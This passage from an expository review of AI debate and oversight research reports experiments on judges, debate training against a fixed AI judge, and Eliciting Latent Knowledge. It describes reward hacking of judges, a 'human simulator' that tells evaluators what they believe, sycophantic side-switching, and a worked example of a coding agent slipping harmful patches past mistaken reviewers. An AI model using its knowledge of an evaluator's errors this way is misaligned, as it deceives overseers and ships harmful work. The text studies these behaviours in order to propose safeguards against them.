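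The sceptics' first answers were right on 62.0% of the claims, almost as often as the mainstream judges' (64.2%), so they were not much like the judges with false general beliefs in the other experiment. Someone can be wrong about masks in general and still be right that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Judges whose first answer to a particular claim was wrong are a better test of whether debate corrects false beliefs.

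Among judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33.3% corrected it after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy. Debate did slightly better than consultancy among less confident judges, but none of these differences is significant. Debate was clearly better at keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Highly confident judges who were right at first abandoned their answer 13.1% of the time with debate and 26.7% with consultancy. Among the least confident judges who were right at first, the figures were 11.8% and 40.7%.

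When a truthful consultant argued against a judge who was wrong, she changed her mind 74.7% of the time, more often than after a debate at any level of confidence. But when a consultant argued for a falsehood against a judge who was right, she kept her answer only 49.3% of the time. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of sessions with one arguing for a falsehood. If judges trusted every consultant equally, consultancy would match debate's 70% accuracy once the consultant was truthful about 70% of the time.

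So if the coding agent is honest and knows about the programmer's mistake, telling her will probably work better than staging a debate. A debate is more useful when she has serious reason to doubt what a single agent tells her. The same applies to the questions about supersonic aircraft and similar topics. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85% of them correctly before seeing any debate. People who simply accepted its honest answers would have been right far more often than those who read a debate, of whom 57.6% were right.

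### Beliefs that come from the AI system

An evaluator may have no opinion until she sees the system's answer, and then start out believing it. *Confirmation Bias* studied this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question:

1. They gave the probability that each answer was right.
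2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking it.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave their final probabilities.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74% correctly without the suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would have been about as accurate if they had done no research and accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

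On average, participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, though less so than for its right answers, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But many took a failure to find evidence against an answer as a reason to believe it. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

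The programmer could make the same mistake while checking the patch. If she searches for how to sort orders by value, she will find many pages showing that the comparison rule is correct. Each will make her more confident in the patch, though none is about her dispatch code.

An opposing debater could point out what sort() does to the original array, but the main experiment had no debates. A preliminary experiment with 192 people included very short debates. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who discussed the questions with it and 73% for people who also read one argument for each answer. The difference between 73% and 75% was not significant. Short debates may have kept people from doing worse than the model, but there is no sign that they made people more accurate than it.

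### Missing a text or missing a skill

Early results on debate looked more favourable partly because the judges lacked information that the debaters could easily supply. In experiments by Akbir Khan and co-authors in 2024, the debaters had read a story that the judge could not see, so a debater could often settle the question by quoting the right passage. Zachary Kenton and co-authors, also in 2024, included mathematics, coding and logic problems that model judges could see in full. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of those results, when nothing was hidden, debate offered little benefit over having the judge answer directly. It could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

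A judge who hasn't read the story has no answer to defend, and a quotation gives her the information she needs. A judge who can't follow a proof has the whole text but needs help checking it. A judge with a false belief has to give up something she thinks she knows. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. The programmer's mistake about sort() falls between these two cases, because one line of documentation contradicts it, but she first has to accept that the line applies to her patch.

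*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines judges who can see everything but are less capable than the debaters. All the participants were AI models. A proposer solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison protocol, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. The score, macro-F1, equally weights recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

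| Debater and judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in score with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

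In the first two pairs, the debater is better than the judge at solving problems by almost the same margin, but debate helped only the first pair. With simpler instructions, the first pair's gain shrank to 7.3 points, and the second pair still gained nothing. Debate helped only the pairs in which the critic was better than the judge at recognising whether a solution was correct, since a judge has nothing to gain from listening to a critic without that advantage.

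The judge also has to check what the critic says. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It apparently summarised the criticism instead of testing the solution itself. Both unsuccessful pairs had this problem and a critic with no advantage, so five pairs aren't enough to show which matters more.

In the successful pairs, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and verdicts with and without the later rounds agreed 94% to 99% of the time. For the patch, one clear objection about sort() might therefore be enough, if the programmer tests it. This is only a suggestion, because the experiment involved no people and no judges who started with false beliefs.

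### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Developers might prefer model judges because they cost less than people, but Carro and colleagues found that debate affected model judges less predictably than human judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

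Since these models knew most of the answers already, the researchers also wrote a false general belief into each judge's instructions. The results differed widely:

| Judge told to hold a false general belief | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

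Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate when it had no assigned belief, but less accurate when it had a false one. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5%. Debate pushed the model further towards whichever belief it had been given. Developers would miss this if they looked only at its average accuracy across true and false beliefs, which barely changed (51.5% to 52.5%).

Some small open models were also sensitive to the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

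These tests may partly measure how models follow instructions. The judges were told to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A person who actually holds a false belief, such as a programmer who thinks sort() makes a copy, doesn't have to reconcile those two instructions.

The COVID-19 study had a similar problem. It gave GPT-4o personas based on the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. After debates in which the debaters did not know the personas, the model was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants. Its verdicts after a debate matched the human judges' 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. In consultancy, personas did raise agreement, from 52.2% to 64.7%. But a model judge that is more accurate than the person it represents is a poor guide to whether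 a debate would correct that person.

### Several judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether panels could make up for individual mistakes. They formed 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate and combined the answers each person gave before any discussion. The share of panels with a correct majority rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases are statistically significant (p = 0.028), but weighting the votes made only two more panels correct.

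These 216 people improved by 13 points individually. Voting increased the gain to 19, roughly as the jury theorem predicts for independent judges. Voting helps once the debate has made most judges right, but it can't replace the debate. When most of a panel held a false general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate, up from 19.4%.

Confidence helped predict accuracy among people. In a larger set of human judgements, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85, though only about a quarter were that confident. Discussion made confidence less informative. In a separate test, 127 people discussed the question in small groups after reading a debate. Their accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% before and 62.2% after), while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

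Panels of model judges with assigned beliefs gained little from voting, and enlarging the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges with a true general belief gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with a false general belief adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time.

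In panels of seven that mixed different models, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing personas.

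## When does knowing the judge's beliefs help an AI system mislead?

An AI system that accurately models the judge's beliefs can tell which of her mistakes it should correct, but also which ones it could exploit. If its reward depends on her approval, it benefits from predicting her errors as well as what she knows.

Suppose a coding agent writes patches for many shops. Each shop has an evening invoice script that needs the array in order of arrival, so a patch that sorts the array directly does harm and one that sorts a copy does not. Of the programmers who review the patches, 60% know that sort() rearranges its input and 40% think it makes a copy. The reviewers who know this approve the copying patch 95% of the time and the direct one 10% of the time. The mistaken reviewers see no point in copying the array first, so they approve the copying patch 70% of the time and the direct one 95%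 of the time.

An agent that can't tell the two groups apart does best by writing the copying patch for everyone. If it can tell them apart, it can either explain sort() to the mistaken group, which works, say, 70% of the time, or give that group the direct patch.

| What the mistaken group receives | Approvals, all programmers | Harmful patches approved |
|---|---|---|
| Copying patch | 85% | 0% |
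| Copying patch with an explanation | 92% | 0% |
| Direct patch | 95% | 38% |

The agent needs the same evaluator model for the explanation and for the direct patch, and the harmful use earns slightly more approval. The agent can learn the harmful use without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earns approval. A penalty for discovered harm could cancel the advantage. It would have to equal 8% of an approval if every harmful patch were discovered, or about eight approvals if only one in a hundred were.

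### Two ways to answer a question

The programmer could ask the agent what order the array will be in that evening. This helps only if the agent answers from what it knows about the code, not from what it expects her to believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training may not produce the first kind of answer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault in which an AI system protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. In some of these videos, the diamond seems to be on its pedestal only because somebody has tampered with the camera. To predict such a video, the predictor must represent the tampering in its internal calculations, although the video doesn't show it. Eliciting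 latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report facts like this.

Developers could add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into terms that people use, so it reports what the system knows.
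- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | No | No |
| A thief took it and tampered clumsily with the camera | No | No |
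| A thief took it and tampered without a visible trace | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters match those labels. The reporters differ only on the last case, which people can't label correctly because they would say "yes" too. Wrong labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches only 980, so training favours the simulator.

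A human simulator uses its model of the evaluator to report what she would conclude instead of answering honestly. If a programmer wrongly thinks sort() makes a copy, the simulator will tell her that the original array is still in order of arrival, even though sort() has reordered it. The better the system predicts her conclusions, the harder it is for her to notice that it is misleading her, because its answers fit what she already thinks.

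Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would necessarily produce the simulator. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, so translating its results might be the most natural way to answer. To find a reliable method, they alternate between proposing a training strategy and describing a case in which it fails. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an example. The proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores anything a person couldn't see. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary without revealing anything the system knows.

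Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems. In their terms, an answer y about a variable Y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if the system's own model of the world makes y at least as probable as any alternative ŷ:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations).

An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that the evaluator considers most likely. They prove two results about systems that perform optimally under every change in conditions:

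- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every such system is an evaluation simulator.
- If she makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may still produce an evaluation simulator.

A programmer who always thinks sort() makes a copy makes a learnable mistake, so the more severe result applies to training on her verdicts. Correcting all her training labels would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that the AI system is honest about patches she later misjudges.

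These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. They don't show how likely the outcome is, and real training methods might favour honest systems for reasons the theorem leaves out. The proofs also assume that the people and the system describe the world with the same variables. They cover training that depends only on behaviour, so Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback based on a system's internal workings.

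There is some evidence that models have knowledge to report. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found patterns related to truth in their activations without using labelled answers. The paper proposes training a model on judgements from oversight of varying quality, then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But none of the training data comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model could learn to imitate an unusually careful person, who would still miss tampering that leaves no visible trace.

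### Choosing the side that suits the judge

A system can use its model of the evaluator to choose which side to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) tested this with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study started with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each model answered every question five times, and then answered reworded versions. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent, and treated each model's usual answer as its prior belief.

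They then told the models to convince a judge and asked which side they would defend. In one condition, they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's prior belief. For instance, a model that had put duty before revenge might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. Models switched sides much more often with this description than without it, in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001).

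The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. For a single model, it would be enough to switch only with the description on 15 of the 145 questions, and only without it on none. Having an opponent didn't consistently discourage switching. Claude and Gemini switched more in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more in debate.

Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, which means siding with one's audience. But the models were told to persuade, and the questions had no agreed right answers, so choosing the easier side was a reasonable way to follow the instructions. The experiment shows that the models used a short description of the judge without being trained to do so, but it doesn't show that they would misstate a fact to please a judge. A coding agent trained on approvals has a similar goal, even if nobody tells it to persuade.

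The experiment also can't show whether switching would have persuaded the judges in the descriptions, because the actual judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with no assigned beliefs and instructions to be objective. With this judge, models won more often when they argued for their prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's prior beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

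The judge's own beliefs might explain why models won when arguing for theirs. On average, the judge, Haiku, chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, even though the debaters changed. Models with similar training probably share many moral views, so a debater arguing for its own belief was often arguing for the judge's too. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that model judges could rate a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs above a well-made argument against it, even when told to assess only the rhetoric. If the same bias affected Haiku, the debates may have rewarded agreement with the judge more than sincerity.

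### Arguments aimed at common errors

Human judges can also favour an argument for reasons unrelated to its truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one debater used a style designed to exploit a known bias in human judgement, such as the tendency to overlook faulty reasoning. The researchers tested four such styles, using each for true accusations in some debates and false ones in others.

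The styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The debater who spoke first won about 67% of the time when it used a style and 50% when its opponent did. The estimated shift is about half of that 17-point difference. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the evidence supports an effect only for the four styles together.

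The average biasing style may have less effect than this. Before the experiment, six model judges read every altered debate. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model switched towards the styled side and none switched away from it, and they rewrote the rest. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the altered arguments. An opponent that could respond might have reduced the shift.

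However, the debaters knew nothing about the person who would judge them. A style that exploits a common bias relies on a very crude evaluator model that is the same for everybody. A debater with a model of a particular programmer could identify errors that few other people make, such as her belief about sort(). The study gives no estimate of how much more influence that would provide.

Recognising a biasing style may have helped participants resist it. The 88 who correctly identified the side that used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants were asked to identify the side after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better judges may look for physical evidence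 anyway, so directing people towards it might not improve their verdicts.

Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when his accuser spoke first and 41% when his accuser spoke second. The speaking order was fixed for each of the four stories, so the stories might explain the difference. By contrast, the model judge used by Carro and colleagues favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns. Developers therefore can't assume that a protocol that corrects for a model judge's biases will also correct for a person's.

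If these styles work, each debater gains from using one whether its claim is true or false, so training would push both debaters towards using them. The effects might then cancel, but Liu and colleagues never tested a debate in which both sides used one. They also told the debaters which styles to use, so the study doesn't show whether training would produce this behaviour without instructions.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

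In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what debaters learn when their reward depends on a judge's verdict. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge replaces human evaluators. The judge here was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that didn't change during training.

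In the baseline, the model submitted a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge assessed each solution eight times. If six verdicts favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results and, in a separate comparison, to reward correct solutions directly.

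| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained two points, closing about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on verified answers. That gain is small, and the difference after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to exploit the judge's errors. At 30% of the way through training, a habit unrelated to the mathematics appeared in about 90% of its solutions.

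Kenton and colleagues scored the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline, but with a critic it stayed stable for much longer and the solver kept its peak accuracy. This would help developers who have no answer key and so couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

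The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary experiments without word limits, its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think such judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it in this study, but they also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors, and 150 words may not be enough for a judge who lacks several premises.

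Instructions did little to change what the critic learned. One version told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Both critics ended up equally adversarial because they were trained with the same reward. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training against a judge still brought it to roughly its usual peak accuracy.

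The researchers then made the judge weaker by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The critic came to rely mostly on false objections, and the judge often accepted them. When the solver could reply to the critic, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge. Allowing a reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

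Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and co-authors, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. They point out that the problems in that study were easier, so the model could solve most of them and assess most solutions before training. Neither study used human judges, and neither shows how debate training would work on questions without checkable answers, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.

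Another result suggests a legitimate use for a model of the judge. When the researchers trained the critic with the right answers, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect the judge was stubborn or gave inconsistent feedback. A critic that could model why the judge rejected a correct claim might have done better, though they didn't test this.

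### What an opponent changes

A critic could also review the coding agent's patches. If it tells a mistaken programmer that sort() rearranges the array and this corrects a share c of such programmers, their approval of the direct patch falls from 95% to

95% − 85% × c.

Once c is above about 0.29, their approval of the direct patch falls below the 70% they give the copying patch, so the agent no longer gains from using their mistake. In the experiment on supersonic aircraft and similar topics, debate corrected about a third of wrong answers. At that rate, approval of the direct patch would fall to about 67%, just low enough to make the copying patch the better choice.

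But a critic that is rewarded for rejections also has a reason to attack the copying patch. Mistaken programmers already think the copy is unnecessary, so the critic can argue from that false belief, even though it would correct the same belief when reviewing the direct patch. If that argument lowers their approval of the copying patch from 70% to 60%, the agent again does better with the direct patch, which they approve 67% of the time.

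Letting the agent reply could reverse this. It could invite the programmer to test sort() on three numbers, which would show her why the copy is necessary. If the reply raised approval of the copying patch above 67%, that patch would again be the better choice. This depends on whether she can check the reply. If the dispute were about a script she couldn't inspect, she would have to decide which of them to believe, and a system that knew her beliefs could fit its claim to them.

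## What rules should govern an AI system's model of its evaluator?

A coding agent can use the same record of a programmer's beliefs to explain sort() to her or to get a harmful patch past her. Without the record, it would go back to explaining too little or too much. Rules could limit what the record contains, who can read it and which parts of the agent's output it may affect. No developer appears to have published a complete set of such rules, but some published documents contain parts of one.

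### What to record, and for how long

Each entry in the record should contain a proposition, a probability, the evidence and a point at which the entry lapses. Suppose the programmer has said that the array will be in "order of arrival, because the sorted list is a new one". The record might then contain these entries:

| Proposition | Probability | Evidence | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows that sort() rearranges its input | 0.05 | Her answer | When she answers another question about sort() |
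| She believes that sort() returns a new list | 0.90 | The reason she gave | When she answers another question about sort() |
| She believes the agent has read every script | 0.70 | She told it to check everything | When this patch is finished |
| She knows which scripts run in the evening | 0.95 | She wrote the schedule | When anyone changes the schedule |

The evidence column keeps the agent from treating its own guess, or a proposal the evaluator ignored, as something the evaluator confirmed. Chen and colleagues saw several models make that mistake.

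An AI system can easily overlook what its evaluator believes the system has read. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, mentions that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. She may then rely on the model to remember something it can no longer see.

Entries need an end date because the facts behind them change. If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody reschedules a script, an entry about the schedule has only a 54% chance of still being correct after a year. OpenAI has a similar rule for agents' permissions. Any agreement between a user and an agent on the scope of a task must include a timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope.

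The record should leave out anything irrelevant to whether she can judge the work, such as her politics. Her checking habits are a harder case, because an agent that knows she rarely looks at the evening scripts could remind her to look, but it could also write patches whose faults appear only in the evening. A separate reviewer should hold that part of the record, since the reminder doesn't have to come from the agent.

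### Who writes it and who reads it

The agent is best placed to identify the premises its argument needs, but it benefits from the evaluator's approval, so it has an incentive to misjudge what she knows. She can't write the whole record of her knowledge and beliefs herself either, because people can't list their own false beliefs. A separate estimator avoids both problems if developers reward it only for accurate predictions. The evaluator can still correct any entry she knows is wrong.

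Even an accurate record may do harm if the agent can read it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that could help developers find out. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p₂ the probability she gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. Their agent score difference is the gap between the rewards for the two arguments. With the scoring rule they use in their experiments, it simplifies to

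2(p₁ − p₂).

Suppose that without the record p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.60, so the difference is 0.40. With the record, the agent is more persuasive whichever side it takes, so p₁ rises to 0.90 and p₂ to 0.85. The difference falls to 0.10, which means the agent has much less to gain from honesty. A developer who tested only honest agents would miss this and conclude that the record helps.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate gave truth the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, and Sudhir and colleagues suspect that questioning a single agent made the judge easier to manipulate. The experiment was small. None of the agents had a profile of the judge, so nobody yet knows how a profile would change these scores.

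In a debate, both debaters should see the same entries, or none. If only one knows that the judge thinks sort() makes a copy, it can build on her mistake without the other noticing. Both debaters should also commit to an answer before they see the record, because the models in the persona experiment often switched sides after reading a description of the judge. The programmer should be able to read her own record, but only after answering any test questions, since an entry about sort() would reveal the answer. An auditor needs the full history, including what the agent did with each entry.

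### When the agent has to ask

The earlier rule for deciding whether a question is worth asking depends on the agent's own estimate of what the evaluator knows. If the agent estimates a 60% chance that she knows, and the possible loss is 60 minutes, asking about sort() saves an average of 18 minutes and takes about 2, including any explanation. If the agent claims to be 99% sure that she knows, asking saves only 0.45 minutes on average, so under the rule it should not ask.

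An agent can therefore avoid drawing attention to sort() by overestimating what the evaluator knows. The estimator, not the agent, should supply the probability that she knows it. Where a mistake would do serious harm, the shop could require a test whatever the estimate is. For example, anyone approving a patch that touches the array might first have to predict the array's order that evening, and giving no answer shouldn't count as correct.

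### The same conclusion for every evaluator

The most important rule concerns what the record may affect. It may shape how the agent explains a conclusion, but not which conclusion the agent gives. Developers can check this by changing the profile while keeping the question fixed. If q is the question, and u and u′ are two profiles, then for every possible answer a,

P(a | q, u) = P(a | q, u′).

The rule compares probabilities because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose developers ask an agent 100 times whether the direct patch is safe, with a profile of a programmer who understands sort(), and 100 times with a profile of one who thinks it makes a copy. The agent answers "unsafe" 96 times with the first profile and 71 times with the second. The gap of 25 points is about five times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and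 the agent is fitting its conclusion to the second programmer's mistake.

Smaller gaps take more runs to detect. Developers would need well over 1,500 runs with each profile to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 96% to 94%. A two-point gap still matters if the agent writes patches for thousands of shops.

An agent that ignores the profile would pass this test but explain the patch the same way to everyone, so developers should check the explanations too. The explanation for the mistaken programmer should cover sort(), and afterwards both programmers should be able to say what order the array will be in.

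An agent can give two people the same conclusion and still leave them with different impressions. For example, it could tell both programmers that the patch is "safe if nothing reads the array later" but mention the invoice script only to the one who would have found it anyway. To prevent this, someone other than the agent can list the facts that would change an informed reviewer's verdict. The agent must then state each fact unless it has good evidence that the person it is addressing already knows it. Explanations chosen by model reconciliation need the same safeguard.

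Developers can keep a model's profile of its evaluator from changing its answers by splitting the work between two copies of the model. The first answers the question without seeing the profile, and the second uses the profile to write the explanation but can't change the answer. This fails if the question reveals the evaluator's belief, as in "Since sort() makes a copy, can the panel run at noon?", so developers should also vary the wording of the question.

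### Where answers may differ

If the programmer asks which of two layouts she would find easier to read, the right answer depends on her. The answers to many practical questions also depend on the person asking. One example in OpenAI's rules is a user with little money who wonders whether to pay for a subscription. The model should tell her that the free plan may be enough, although it might recommend a paid plan to someone with different needs. Her needs are part of the question, so anyone with the same needs should get the same answer.

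The agent should also treat what the evaluator knows about the code as part of the question. If she mentions that the courier's software reads the array overnight, that fact bears on the patch, and the agent should change its answer. In the changed-profile test, developers should give the agent that fact with both profiles and vary only what it knows about her.

The evaluator's opinion can also be evidence, which makes it harder to defend a strict rule that stops the agent from adjusting its confidence in response. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a patch is safe, but a specialist who is right 80% of the time about both safe and unsafe patches says it is unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence should fall to about 69%. The opinion of a novice who is right half the time about both kinds of patch should not change it.

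The strict rule still has a good justification when the specialist is the evaluator. If the agent includes her doubt in its answer and she takes the answer as an independent opinion, she counts her own doubt twice. She can combine the two opinions correctly only if the agent reports what it thought before hearing hers. The agent could give both figures, 90% without her opinion and 69% with it, as long as it labels them clearly.

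Developers also make exceptions for children. When someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI wants the model to say that some people believe in her and some don't, since a parent may be listening with a child, and it counts a flat "no" as a violation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe further rules, added in December 2025, for users aged 13 to 17. These exceptions may be sensible for a consumer product, but someone who approves patches needs a direct answer.

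### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws the distinction closest to the changed-profile rule. A model may adapt its tone and style to hints about what the user wants, but it should change its standards of truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction. OpenAI promises that personalisation in its own consumer products will never override these standards. It encourages other companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it.

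The exception for explicit instructions is too broad for oversight. A company that builds on the model can tell it to argue one side of a political question, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. If a model reviewing code were given a similar instruction, the programmer would approve patches based on slanted answers. When a person's verdict is used to train a system or decide whether to release it, nobody with a stake in the verdict should be able to change the factual standard for the system's answers.

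OpenAI also forbids its models from steering users towards the models' own agendas, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. By default, deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding counts as lying. This covers an agent that notices the programmer's mistake about sort() and stays silent. It may not cover an agent that never checks what she believes, because that agent withholds nothing deliberately. The rule against agendas does little to restrain debaters, because the protocol assigns each of them a side.

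OpenAI discourages sycophancy by comparing a good model to a conscientious employee who politely pushes back instead of agreeing to everything. It also tells the model to presume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person. The model should avoid trivial questions, but ask before taking an action with serious consequences if the user may have made a mistake. These presumptions concern what people want, so they don't settle whether an agent may presume that a programmer knows what sort() does. An August 2026 update clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises. That should help when the programmer states her mistaken belief, but if she doesn't, the model must first infer it.

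These rules mostly don't cover how long a profile lasts. OpenAI says the Model Spec covers the model, not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory. It also says its current models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Its published test suite uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, whereas a changed-profile test needs many runs of the same question.

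Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a different approach to manipulation. It allows Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. An agent that doesn't mention sort() because the programmer would otherwise reject the patch fails this check. An agent that doesn't mention it because its record indicates she already knows about it would pass, even if the record is wrong. The check doesn't test the record's accuracy, so developers have to measure that separately.

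### Scoring the record

The average squared error used earlier to score the agent's predictions is called the Brier score. For n questions, it is

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of a right answer to question i, and xᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An estimator can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If it believes that she has a 0.7 chance of answering correctly, it expects a score of 0.21 for predicting 0.7 and 0.30 for predicting certainty.

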